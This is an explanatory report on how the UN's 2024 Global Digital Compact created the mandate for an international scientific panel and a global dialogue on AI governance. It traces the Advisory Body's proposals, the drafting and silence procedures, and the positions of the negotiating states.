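# How the Global Digital Compact of 2024 created the mandate for a UN AI panel and dialogue

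## What the Compact is and how the General Assembly creates a new body

The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is an agreement on digital technology that United Nations member states adopted on 22 September 2024. Most of it concerns internet access, the digital economy, online safety and data, and its last part concerns artificial intelligence (AI). In paragraph 56, states commit to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), a group of experts who assess what research shows about AI. They also commit to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a recurring meeting where governments and others discuss how to govern AI. They settled little else about either body, and in paragraph 57 they ordered a second negotiation to decide who would sit on the Panel, how the Dialogue would run and what each would produce. That negotiation ended on 26 August 2025,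 when the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 (the 2025 resolution). The Panel now has 40 members.

### An annex to a resolution

All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, which acts by adopting resolutions, and each state has one vote. The Compact is Annex I to resolution 79/1, the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024), whose catalogue entry lists it alongside a Declaration on Future Generations. It is not a treaty, and no government signed or ratified it. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs explains in its handbook on the Assembly that resolutions do not bind member states, except for decisions on their contributions to the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets. Each government is responsible for carrying out the rest.

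A resolution can still change the UN itself. The Assembly uses resolutions to give tasks to the UN's staff and to its own subsidiary bodies, and Article 22 of the UN Charter lets it create whatever subsidiary bodies it needs for its work. The Assembly can therefore deliver the Compact's promise of a scientific panel within the UN with one more resolution, while the promise to connect every school and hospital to the internet depends on money and action in each country.

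The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* first states its goal and thirteen principles, then groups its commitments under five objectives. The first four are to close digital divides, widen inclusion in the digital economy, foster a safe digital space that respects human rights, and advance data governance. The fifth, in paragraphs 50 to 63, is to "enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity". The Compact applies only "in the non-military domain", and states repeated this limit in the 2025 resolution. Autonomous weapons are therefore outside the remit of both the Panel and the Dialogue.

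### From the 2020 Roadmap to the Summit of the Future

The idea of a UN body on AI is older than the idea of the Compact. On 11 June 2020 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, issued the *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* in response to proposals from a panel on digital cooperation that he had convened. In it he named three gaps in international work on AI. Developing countries were largely absent from the main forums. There was no common platform to bring together the more than 160 existing sets of AI ethics and governance principles. And public authorities lacked the expertise to oversee the technology.

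His remedy was an advisory body on AI cooperation, made up of member states, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society groups. It would give guidance to him and to the "international community", and could serve as a forum for sharing good practice and comparing views on standards. The 2020 proposal thus combined expert advice and political discussion in one body, while the Compact separates them into the Panel and the Dialogue. Guterres formed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) only in October 2023, after changing its make-up. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, a report by a research institute that follows UN talks, lists 39 members from 33 countries, all serving in a personal capacity, with no seats for states or companies.

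The Compact came out of a different process. In September 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary, world leaders pledged to improve digital cooperation, among other things, and asked Guterres for recommendations. He answered with a report called *Our Common Agenda*, which he presented to the Assembly on 10 September 2021, as IISD reported at the time. In the United Nations text of that report he proposed that governments, companies and civil society agree on a Global Digital Compact at a "Summit of the Future". He suggested five subjects for it:

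- connecting people who are still offline
- keeping the internet from fragmenting
- giving people options over how others use their data
- applying human rights online
- holding those responsible to account for discrimination and misleading content

A single sentence on AI followed: the Compact "could also promote regulation of artificial intelligence" so that it matched shared global values. The passage does not mention or imply a scientific panel or a standing dialogue.

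Guterres wanted the Summit to meet in September 2023. States held only a preparatory meeting of ministers that month and scheduled the Summit for 22 and 23 September 2024. The delay probably mattered a good deal for AI, because a Compact adopted in September 2023 would have come before the Advisory Body existed. By May 2023 Guterres had linked the two in a policy brief on the Compact, promising to start work on the Advisory Body by the end of the year and to have it present options for international governance. These might include "an AI Accord, connected to the Global Digital Compact process", according to Macau Business' *UN chief proposes Global Digital Compact to mitigate risks of digital technologies*.

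### How states negotiate a text

A single government writes the first draft of most Assembly resolutions and steers it to adoption. For larger matters, the Assembly often asks its President, whom it elects each year, to organise the talks. The President appoints one or more ambassadors as facilitators, called co-facilitators when there are two, to chair the meetings, hear objections and write the drafts. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a page that tracks the process, lists Rwanda and Sweden as the Compact's first co-facilitators, from October 2022. Zambia replaced Rwanda in October 2023.

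Co-facilitators usually begin with a paper that lists possible elements but proposes no wording. They then issue the first full text, called the zero draft. Delegations go through it in meetings called readings, and the co-facilitators then issue a revision, Rev. 1, and as many more as they need. The Compact reached Rev. 4.

Small edits between these drafts can matter a great deal. In the zero draft of April 2024, the fifth objective was to govern "emerging technologies, including AI", whereas the adopted wording covers only AI. In Rev. 2 of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 26 June, states still based their digital cooperation partly on international humanitarian law, the law that applies in war. The equivalent sentence in the final text omits that reference, and a few lines earlier the text includes the words "in the non-military domain". Comparing drafts dates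 a change to within a few weeks but does not identify the government that asked for it. That would require a compilation text, in which square brackets tie each proposal to the state behind it.

When a text seems close to agreement, the co-facilitators may place it under a silence procedure. They set a deadline, delegations consult their capitals, and the text counts as agreed if no state objects in time. An objection "breaks silence" and normally reopens the talks. IISD's *UN Bodies Formalize Silence Procedure for Decision Making During Pandemic* records that delegations had long used the method informally before the Assembly adopted a temporary formal version in March 2020, when the pandemic stopped in-person meetings. The procedure settles only the wording, so the Assembly must still adopt the text at a formal meeting.

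There it usually acts by consensus, meaning that nobody asks for a vote. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, since a government may dislike a text and still let it pass. The adoption of the Pact and the Compact is an example. Russia tabled a last-minute amendment, complaining that the negotiations had lacked transparency, and six other states co-sponsored it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024). The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, according to a United Nations press release. The Assembly then adopted the Pact, with the Compact inside it, without a vote. Russia did not insist on one, but its delegate Vershinin said that his country was "distancing itself from the consensus" on both texts. The objections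 he stressed, as reported by the Russian news agency TASS, concerned disarmament and the role of non-governmental organisations in UN human rights work, not AI.

The paragraphs on AI use two more expressions that need explaining. "Terms of reference and modalities" are the rules that set a body's purpose, membership and working methods. The second negotiation was entirely about these rules, and it ended with the UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). A meeting "in the margins" of an existing event takes place alongside it, so it needs no separate conference. In the resolution, states gave the Dialogue up to two days a year on this basis. The 2026 session was attached to the AI for Good summit in Geneva, run by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and the 2027 session to a UN forum on science and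 technology in New York.

### Why the details came second

Promising a body first and designing it later is common practice at the UN, though it is sometimes a form of evasion. In September 2005, world leaders resolved to create a Human Rights Council and left its size, membership and methods to further talks. The General Assembly founded the Council six months later, by resolution 60/251.

Time is part of the explanation. A summit has a fixed date, and heads of government need a finished text to adopt. The co-facilitators of the Compact had less than six months between the zero draft and the Summit to complete a text that ranged from broadband prices to data governance. Work on the Panel and the Dialogue alone later took more than seven months. The calendar on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page shows five readings of the 2025 zero draft, three of its first revision and three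 further revisions. The same work probably could not have fitted into the summer of 2024.

When a text needs consensus, any delegation can hold it up by objecting, so each unsettled detail puts the whole package at risk. Few details divide governments more than who gets a seat and who chooses the members, and negotiators can protect the rest of the text by moving these questions into a separate process. The Assembly's budget committee must also consider any draft resolution that would require spending beyond the UN's programme budget before the Assembly can act on it, and no one can estimate a panel's cost until its size and workload are decided.

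An early promise also helps supporters of a new body because UN negotiators treat wording from earlier resolutions as "agreed language" and fall back on it when they cannot agree on anything new. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs notes that such wording carries more weight if the Assembly adopted it by consensus. Once the Compact had passed, a government that disliked the idea of a panel could still argue over its membership or its reports, but would have found it awkward to argue against having one at all. In the preamble to the 2025 resolution, states even recalled that the Assembly had "decided to establish" the Panel in 2024, although the verb in the Compact is "commit".

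A second negotiation creates uncertainty because it gives reluctant governments another chance to narrow what they accepted in principle, and it can fail. If talks under the President end without consensus, the Assembly usually adopts a procedural decision, which sometimes only asks for more consultations at a later session. Consensus can also break down at the second stage, as it did over the Human Rights Council, which the Assembly created by 170 votes to 4. Neither happened with the Panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly catalogue entry.

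### Timeline, October 2023 to August 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Guterres forms the Advisory Body; Sweden and Zambia become co-facilitators of the Compact |
| December 2023 | The Advisory Body publishes its interim report |
| 21 March 2024 | The Assembly adopts resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI |
| 1 April 2024 | The co-facilitators issue the zero draft of the Compact |
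| 26 June 2024 | Rev. 2 of the Compact |
| 1 July 2024 | The Assembly adopts resolution 78/311, on building AI capacity in developing countries |
| 27 August 2024 | Rev. 4 of the Compact |
| 19 September 2024 | The Advisory Body publishes its final report |
| 22 September 2024 | The Assembly adopts the Pact for the Future, with the Compact as Annex I |
| 17 January 2025 | First consultation on the terms of reference for the Panel and the Dialogue |
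| 19 March 2025 | Zero draft of the 2025 resolution |
| 15 May to 17 July 2025 | Rev. 1 to Rev. 4 of the 2025 drafts |
| 26 August 2025 | The Assembly adopts resolution 79/325 and so establishes the Panel and the Dialogue |

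## What the Advisory Body proposed and how its ideas reached the negotiators

Guterres gave the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI a year to write two reports and asked it to consider whether AI needed its own international agency. The terms of reference, which appear at the back of its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), set deadlines of 31 December 2023 for the first report and 31 August 2024 for the second. Donors paid for the work. Guterres chose the 39 members from more than 2,000 nominations, according to a UN (2024) press release. Some nominations came from governments and others from a public call for candidates. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a former Spanish secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google.

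The members finished an interim report in under two months and then consulted for about five months. They held 18 "deep dives", which were meetings of specialists on subjects such as agriculture, children and the future of work, and received more than 250 written submissions. They also had the office of Guterres's technology envoy survey experts about the risks of AI. The office started with its own contacts and those of the members, then widened the list through referrals. About half of the 348 respondents came from outside the Western group of states, but the sample was not representative. More than 2,000 people took part in the consultations, most of them probably already active in the field. The final report expresses a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point in it.

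### The 118 countries

The Advisory Body identified a "global governance deficit". It found that many AI principles and forums already existed, but that whole regions had no part in them, the forums did not work together, and too few commitments led to action.

The best-known number in the report concerns the first of these complaints. The members took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and counted which governments had endorsed each one:

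- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI (2022 to 2024)
- a statement by the digital ministers of the G7 (2023)
- the declaration of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom (2023)
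- the ministerial statement of the follow-up summit in Seoul (2024)

Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 were party to none of the seven texts. They included 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of the 23 East European states and none of the 29 in the Western group. The G7 countries were the only ones party to all seven, which is unsurprising because one of the texts was a G7 statement.

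The method also affects the larger number. The members left out regional agreements, and they did not count a country as taking part merely because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. They also left out the UN's own work, including the ethics recommendation that its education and science agency, UNESCO, adopted in 2021 and the two Assembly resolutions of 2024. Some of the seven initiatives were by invitation, while others were open to governments that wished to join later, so a country's absence can mean exclusion or lack of interest. The sample was drawn largely from groups of richer states, so it was bound to show a gap between regions. This is close to the members' own point, however, because governments had been doing much of the work on AI governance in these groups.

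The Advisory Body's members identified 29 documents on AI from UN bodies and related organisations, none of them binding. They found no UN body with a mandate for the whole subject. Each agency deals mainly with one kind of ministry. UNESCO, for example, works with education and science ministries, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) works with telecommunications ministries.

### The seven recommendations

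The Advisory Body answered with seven proposals:

1. An independent international scientific panel on AI
2. A twice-yearly policy dialogue on AI governance
3. An exchange where standards bodies and others compare AI standards and look for gaps
4. A network of centres that train people and share computing power and data
5. A global fund for AI, for countries that lack these resources
6. A global framework for the data that developers use to train AI
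7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest

Experts from many disciplines would serve on the scientific panel voluntarily and in a personal capacity. The panel would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, identifying where scientists agree and where more research is needed. It would also issue a quarterly digest on an area where AI could help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's targets for 2030, and ad hoc reports when new risks or serious gaps in governance emerged.

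The panel would mainly collect and explain other people's research, partly because companies with expensive AI laboratories know much more about the technology than most governments do. It would not necessarily do research of its own. The Advisory Body suggested 30 to 50 members, nominated by states or by themselves, and a first term of three to five years, which could continue after a review by the Secretary-General. Members would meet mostly online, with perhaps two full meetings a year in person, and could form working groups on particular themes. A steering committee would set the research agenda and review the results.

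The obvious model for the AI panel was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose experts assess climate research for governments. The members praised it but warned against directly copying it or any other existing body. They wanted the AI panel to reach its findings and conclusions independently. That seems to rule out having governments approve report summaries line by line, as the IPCC does, although the members did not discuss the point.

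The Advisory Body borrowed from climate policy in linking the panel to the policy dialogue. The dialogue would discuss the panel's reports, much as the annual UN climate conference draws on the IPCC's. It would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings, focusing more on opportunities at one session and more on risks at the other. Governments would lead one part of each session, and companies and civil society groups would contribute to another. The Advisory Body left open whether every state would attend or only a rotating group with a fair regional balance.

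Besides discussing the panel's work, participants would share good practice and try to make different countries' rules compatible. They would also voluntarily report significant AI incidents that "stretched or exceeded" the capacity of state agencies to respond. This was the most concrete task in the proposal. The members compared it with what states do through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on nuclear safety and through the World Health Organization on disease outbreaks. Both systems rest partly on binding duties to notify, but the dialogue would have had none. The members also did not intend the dialogue to govern AI as a whole, which they called "impossible and undesirable" because states' interests differ too much.

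### Why there was no agency

The terms of reference invited "detailed recommendations" on a new international agency. The members discussed one at some length. It might have set safety standards, monitored dangerous systems, investigated incidents and verified that states met their obligations, but the members declined to recommend it for the time being.

During the consultations, responses to the Advisory Body's interim report indicated that states would need to accept treaty obligations before anyone could enforce them, and that the case for enforcement had not yet been made, although some respondents asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". The Advisory Body also found that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation, and it wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year. It therefore preferred a panel, a dialogue and a small office,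 which could use existing staff and administrative arrangements and cost less than separate bodies with separate secretariats.

The members also doubted the most popular comparison, which was with the IAEA. Under the IAEA's bargain, states share the peaceful uses of nuclear energy in return for guarantees against weapons. Nuclear programmes depend on particular materials, and the weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide. The members expected none of this to be true of AI-based weapons, and the most powerful AI capabilities are spread across companies as well as states.

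This argument is mostly about what governments would accept, and only secondarily about what the risks require. The members seem to have been uneasy about it. They wrote that AI was so fast and opaque that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge. They listed signs that might justify a stronger institution, among them the prospect of systems that nobody can control, or that nobody can trace to a responsible person or state, and indications of "superintelligence". In the meantime, the scientific panel could commission research on the question. The panel was therefore a partial substitute for the agency, since its experts would watch for signs that states might need one.

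### Were the recommendations the source of paragraph 56?

The usual account is that the Advisory Body recommended a panel and a dialogue, and states then agreed to both. This account appears in the slides for *Governing AI for Humanity*, the report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, under the words "several recommendations from the report taken up in the GDC" (the Compact).

The dates show that this cannot be literally true. The Advisory Body published its final report on 19 September 2024, and the Assembly adopted the Compact three days later. But the co-facilitators had issued their zero draft on 1 April, and paragraph 49 of that draft already committed states to "an International Scientific Panel on AI" and "an annual global dialogue on AI governance". By Rev. 3, of 11 July, the wording was close to final. According to its UN web page, the Advisory Body held its last in-person meeting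 in Singapore at the end of May and produced the final report in under three months, so its members probably did most of the writing between June and August.

The Advisory Body's final report was originally due in July 2024, according to a funding application from UNDP (2023), the UN's development agency. Several governments wanted the Compact to take account of it. When the co-facilitators presented the zero draft on 5 April, Australia and Canada both warned against pre-empting the Advisory Body's conclusions, according to the automatically generated transcript in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024). Singapore, speaking for 55 small states, asked negotiators to leave the AI language open while the Advisory Body refined its recommendations. The European Union asked how the proposals related to the coming report. Negotiators nevertheless settled most of the wording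 before the report was published.

The interim report is a better candidate, because it was available more than three months before the zero draft. It centred on a list of seven functions for international AI governance, which a UN (2023) press release presented as tasks for "a potential institution". The list describes the work that needs doing but does not specify which bodies should do it. The Advisory Body reprinted the list in its final report, ordered from the "softest" function to the "hardest". Much of the list closely matches text in the United Nations zero draft.

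| Function in the interim report | Nearest wording in the zero draft |
|---|---|
| Horizon-scanning and building scientific consensus | "promote scientific consensus"; Panel reports that draw on "horizon-scanning initiatives" |
| Interoperability and alignment with norms | "support interoperability and the harmonization of norms" |
| Mediating standards, safety and risk management frameworks | A dialogue on "governance, risk management and safety frameworks" |
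| Facilitating development and use, including liability and cross-border training and testing of models | Agreements on "cross-border training, testing, liability and settlements" |
| International collaboration on data, compute and talent for the SDGs | Cooperation around "AI compute, data, talent and benchmarks" |
| Reporting and peer review | None in the AI paragraphs |
| Norm elaboration, compliance and accountability | None in the AI paragraphs |

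Whoever wrote the AI paragraphs of the zero draft had almost certainly read the interim list or worked with the people who wrote it. Two drafters working separately might both mention interoperability or risk management, which are common terms in this field, but they would be much less likely to both group liability with the cross-border training and testing of models. One sentence in paragraph 46 of the draft also covers scientific consensus, interoperability, norms, safety standards and risk management in the same order as the list. The draft stops at the fifth function and omits the last two, which are the hardest.

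Some of this remained in paragraph 55 of the adopted Compact, where states say what they will do about AI before they turn to the two new bodies. ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* reproduces part of that paragraph. States promise to help developing countries "access, develop, use and govern" AI and to direct it towards sustainable development, which restates the aim of the fifth function more generally. They also promise to promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI systems. The seventh function pairs accountability with compliance, but in paragraph 56 states gave neither the Panel nor the Dialogue the job of checking compliance.

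### Briefings and the technology envoy

Ambassador Chola Milambo of Zambia, one of the co-facilitators, confirmed the connection when presenting the zero draft on 5 April. He said that its AI proposals reflected priorities from the Assembly's March resolution on AI, "the ongoing work of the high-level advisory body on AI", and contributions from states and others. Romania's ambassador remarked at the same meeting that some of the Advisory Body's proposals were already in the text. Switzerland was more critical and asked for a thorough analysis of gaps before states decided how to carry out the functions in the interim report. All three statements are in the Digital Watch transcript.

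The Advisory Body also had regular access to the negotiators. Its list of engagements includes a presentation of the interim report to member states on 12 January 2024 and further updates on 25 March and 22 April. The March update came twelve days after the Advisory Body's members had finished a meeting in Geneva and one week before the zero draft. It would have been a natural occasion to describe a panel and a dialogue, but the list gives only its date and title. The public record does not identify who turned a list of tasks into two bodies between December and April.

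The Advisory Body's ideas most likely reached the negotiators through the office of the technology envoy. The envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, was a member of the Advisory Body, and his office housed its secretariat. On 5 April China thanked the UN Secretariat, of which the office is part, for its work in preparing the zero draft. The Chinese delegate did not say which officials had helped, but they very likely included the envoy's staff. The staff also visited China from 9 to 12 April and Brussels and Paris on 25 and 26 April, while governments were working out their positions on the zero draft, and the Advisory Body counts both trips among its own consultations. If the same officials served both the Advisory Body and the Compact negotiations, the two could have produced similar wording without a formal handover.

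The zero draft also drew on ideas from outside the Advisory Body. The co-facilitators gave "government AI safety institutes" seats in the dialogue and referred to national AI safety summits, which suggests the influence of the process that began at Bletchley Park. The Advisory Body's recommendation for a dialogue mentions neither the institutes nor the summits. The United Kingdom had also commissioned an international scientific report on advanced AI before the zero draft appeared, so the Advisory Body was not alone in wanting a shared scientific assessment.

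On this evidence, the Advisory Body's work up to March 2024 clearly influenced the AI section of the zero draft, and probably the choice of a panel and a dialogue too. The evidence that its final report influenced the Compact is much weaker. Paragraph 56 places the Dialogue in the margins of existing UN meetings, as the report's second recommendation does. But it does not include the recommended annual report, quarterly digest, ad hoc reports on new risks, second yearly meeting or sharing of incidents.

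### Did the final report follow the drafts?

The negotiations may also have influenced the Advisory Body. Its members wrote with the Compact in mind, and in the final report they called it one of two "policy windows" in which states could set up AI governance processes open to all countries. Their preference for light institutions also matches what governments had told the co-facilitators. On 5 April the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and the European Union all objected to duplication or questioned the need for new structures, and several brought up the cost. By September the Advisory Body was citing states' reluctance to create an expensive organisation as a reason for keeping its own proposals modest.

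The wording on when the dialogue would meet fits this explanation particularly well. In the zero draft the dialogue was annual, with no mention of existing meetings. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* records that Rev. 1 changed it to an "International Contact Group on AI Governance", also meeting once a year. In both the Advisory Body's final report and the adopted Compact, it takes place in the margins of existing UN meetings. Since the negotiators' text was nearly complete by 11 July, they may well have had this solution before the Advisory Body published it. But the Advisory Body's members were consulting the same governments throughout the spring, and both groups could have reached it after hearing the same complaints about money.

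The final report differs from the drafts of the Compact. The members kept two meetings a year when the zero draft and Rev. 1 had one, and they proposed an annual main report where the zero draft had reports every six months. In paragraph 63 of the Compact, which the Advisory Body quotes in its slides, states ask the Secretary-General to take account of the Body's recommendations on a global fund for AI. Unless the negotiators added those words in the last three days, they knew of the idea before the report came out. They did not credit the Advisory Body in paragraph 56. Its suggestions on the panel's size and reports and on the frequency of the dialogue could still be useful in the second negotiation, where all of these questions were open.

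## How the text was negotiated from April to September 2024

The co-facilitators, Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia, meant to finish the Compact by early July. In a letter that Lucien (2024) forwarded to an internet governance mailing list, they set aside 3 July for any further talks. They hoped for consensus before the High-Level Political Forum, the UN's yearly July meeting on the Sustainable Development Goals, but the text was still changing in September.

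The first rounds went fairly smoothly. In a United Nations (2024) letter of 15 May, the co-facilitators wrote that many delegations considered the zero draft a solid basis for talks. In June, states went through Rev. 1 section by section. Then the schedule began to slip. A United Nations (2024) letter of 3 June gives 20 June as the date for presenting Rev. 2, but United Nations Rev. 2 is dated 26 June, only a week before the last day set aside for consultations.

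| Text | Date | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 1 April | Presentation on 5 April, first reading on 2 and 3 May |
| Rev. 1 | 15 May | Presentation on 16 May, second reading on 6 and 7 June |
| Rev. 2 | 26 June | Last scheduled consultation on 3 July |
| Rev. 3 | 11 July | Silence procedure from 12 to 16 July, which several governments broke |
| Rev. 4 | 27 August | Silence procedure until 29 August |
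| Further text | 6 September | Adoption on 22 September |

The Advisory Body's final report leaked between Rev. 2 and Rev. 3. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a retired professor of internet policy, dates the leak to 2 July in *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), a bulletin for the German domain registry DENIC. The bulletin lists the same seven recommendations that the Advisory Body published in September, so delegations could have read them before Rev. 3 came out. The leak came too late to explain the choice of a panel and a dialogue, but it weakens the argument that the final report could not have affected the wording.

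### Who broke the silence in July

The co-facilitators sent Rev. 3 to governments on Friday 12 July. According to ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, governments had until 3 p.m. New York time the following Tuesday to object. That left them little more than two working days to clear a text that covered topics from school connectivity to AI. An objection would reopen only the passage it concerned.

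Several governments refused. *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (Surasky, 2024) names the European Union, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the G77, the main negotiating group of developing countries at the UN. Kleinwächter adds Russia and puts the total at "more than 10 states", which must count each group as one, since the EU alone has 27 members.

The objections on internet governance are the best documented. On 17 July Veni Markovski of ICANN listed the passages he knew governments had reopened. Several concerned the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers and activists discuss the internet. Another was a promise to refrain from internet shutdowns. He listed only subjects that ICANN follows, so the absence of AI from his list does not show that governments had left the AI passages alone.

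States very probably reopened the AI paragraphs. Surasky, who relied on indirect information, says three areas were being renegotiated: internet governance, the follow-up to the Compact, and the AI scheme in paragraphs 49 to 56. Kleinwächter reports that Western governments criticised the chapters on data governance, AI and follow-up, which proposed new institutions and processes, as well as the weak support for the IGF. Neither writer identifies the sentences on AI that governments disputed, and both may have heard from the same diplomats. Surasky's article also attributes the Assembly's two AI resolutions to the wrong countries. But *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), by DNSRF, a research group on the internet's naming system, also mentions AI as a point of contention.

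The Panel and the Dialogue do not seem to have been the main obstacle. Their wording was already close to final in Rev. 3, and when Fiona Alexander (2024) circulated Rev. 4 on 28 August, she noted that both bodies "remain". The changes to the text on internet governance were more visible. DNSRF found that the co-facilitators had brought back "enhanced cooperation", a phrase from 2005 that some governments read as support for more state control of internet policy. They had also played down the UN's information society summits of 2003 and 2005, which produced the IGF.

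The dispute over human rights was mainly about internet shutdowns. Rev. 3 required any restriction on access to be legal, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. According to DNSRF, Rev. 4 required only that restrictions comply with national legislation and international law.

It is unclear whether finance was among the reopened subjects. Surasky does not list it, but he shows that Rev. 3 had badly weakened the finance provisions. For example, the co-facilitators had replaced a global fund for AI with a request for financing options. The G77 very likely minded, although its objections are undocumented.

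The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) lists two more disputes, over cross-border data flows and the military use of technology. The co-facilitators had settled the military dispute by July, at least in the text. A subscriber pointed out in reply to Alexander that the words "non-military domain" qualified four separate passages on capacity-building in Rev. 2. From Rev. 3 on, the words appeared once, near the start, and applied to the whole Compact, including its AI section.

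### What governments wanted on AI

On 7 October 2024, two weeks after the adoption, the Assembly met so that governments could record their views on the Pact and the Compact. The official record, the United Nations' *18th plenary meeting* (2024), is the clearest evidence of what the main parties wanted on AI. Its weakness is that the delegates already knew the result and were partly preparing for the next negotiation.

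The United States said it was proud to have supported the Compact. On AI, it warned against duplication and stressed that nothing in the text mandated a new UN office, which was the Advisory Body's seventh recommendation and which the United States did not support. The American delegate raised no objection to the Panel or the Dialogue. Similarly, the United Kingdom wanted UN bodies to complement work going on elsewhere, and Switzerland insisted that both new bodies build on existing mechanisms.

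The European Union was more interested in how the two bodies would work. It wanted both to include human rights and the participation of non-governmental groups from the start. It also asked states to avoid repeating discussions already under way in Geneva and at the IGF. It described a global AI fund as "only one potential option" for paying for AI training and capacity in poorer countries.

China wanted the UN to lead on AI governance. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, complained of governance "monopolized by a small circle" and called for universally recognised rules and standards, along with a mechanism in which every country could take part on equal terms. These demands went well beyond paragraph 56, which gives neither the Panel nor the Dialogue the power to make rules. China may have accepted them as a first step.

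The two resolutions on AI that the Assembly adopted during the negotiations show the same difference in emphasis. The United States led the first, resolution 78/265 of 21 March, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development. China introduced the second, resolution 78/311 of 1 July, on international cooperation in building AI capacity. The American title names qualities that AI systems should have, while the Chinese one mentions only cooperation and capacity-building. But the difference is limited. DENIC describes both resolutions as primarily aimed at developing countries and at preventing an "AI divide", and the Assembly adopted the Chinese text unanimously.

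Both governments were competing for the support of the same countries. Kleinwächter treats the Chinese resolution as part of the Global AI Governance Initiative that China had presented in October 2023. On 4 July, three days after the vote, China hosted an AI conference in Shanghai and issued a declaration on AI governance. Neither resolution set up a new institution, so states had to decide in the Compact negotiations whether they wanted one. Surasky found it incredible that Rev. 3 mentioned neither resolution.

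The G77's position is the hardest to establish. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, quoted in *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* (Hendrix, 2024), saw China and the G77 as an "impressive, united front" for a more state-driven approach to digital technology. Surasky reported clashes inside the group and said developing countries wanted AI treated as a global good. Both could be right, since governments can agree that states should be in charge and still disagree about AI.

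Individual developing countries were more specific on 7 October. Cuba asked the Assembly's President to help establish the Panel and wanted the Secretary-General to propose a global AI fund "without delay". Iran demanded that any mechanism for governing AI respect national sovereignty and give all member states an equal part. The second negotiation would have to deal with countries' demands for a seat.

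### Complaints about the closed talks

The co-facilitators had published the zero draft and the first two revisions, but did not publish Rev. 3 when they sent it to governments. On 19 July, 35 organisations and two individuals protested in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024). They pointed out that Rev. 3 invited them to endorse the Compact and help carry it out, although states alone had negotiated it. They wanted states to consult outside groups before agreeing to new bodies, and cited the paragraphs on the Panel and the Dialogue among their examples. They also feared that digital policy was moving to New York, where civil society groups have less access to the UN than they do to many of the existing forums.

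The secrecy was far from complete. ICANN discussed Rev. 3 in a webinar the day before the deadline, and Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024) called its passages on internet governance a "good compromise". It was much harder for outsiders to learn what happened next. According to DNSRF, one government official would say only that it was fair to assume there were objections to "most issues of importance to us".

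The co-facilitators do not seem to have answered the complaint in public, but the UN did respond in practice. Its website now lists Rev. 3 among the drafts, and Jean (2024), in *On why the UN Global Digital Compact is a Trojan horse*, wrote around 11 August that the UN had "finally made public" the text. The UN then invited outside groups to an online session on 22 August. The previous session on its calendar was on 21 June, so these groups had no formal hearing during the two months in which governments rejected Rev. 3 and began to rework it. DNSRF described the August session as a series of two-minute statements with little debate. Rev. 4 followed five days later, which left hardly any time to use what the speakers had said.

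In a letter of 19 August, the Internet Governance Forum (2024) acknowledged that the process had been hard for all involved and praised the co-facilitators' "good faith and diligence".

At the October meeting, Pakistan also criticised the method on behalf of a "like-minded group" of 16 states, including China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Egypt. The group had wanted states to negotiate line by line instead of working from the co-facilitators' successive drafts, and it asked that the method used for the Pact and its annexes not become a precedent. Although civil society groups thought that states had shut them out, Russia suspected that these groups had been too close to the drafting and said it still did not understand what role non-governmental organisations had played in the revisions. South Africa disagreed with the critics and called the negotiations "intensive and transparent".

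### The last drafts

Rev. 4 went to governments on 27 August under a silence procedure that ran until 3 p.m. on 29 August. It is unclear whether anyone objected, but by mid-September members of the ICANN list were quoting a version dated 6 September, so the co-facilitators had probably made at least one more revision. Israel Rosas of the Internet Society, replying to Alexander, had welcomed Rev. 4 as an acceptable compromise that put off the contentious topics by "kicking the can down the road". He was thinking mainly of internet governance, but the co-facilitators had also left the design of both AI bodies to a second negotiation.

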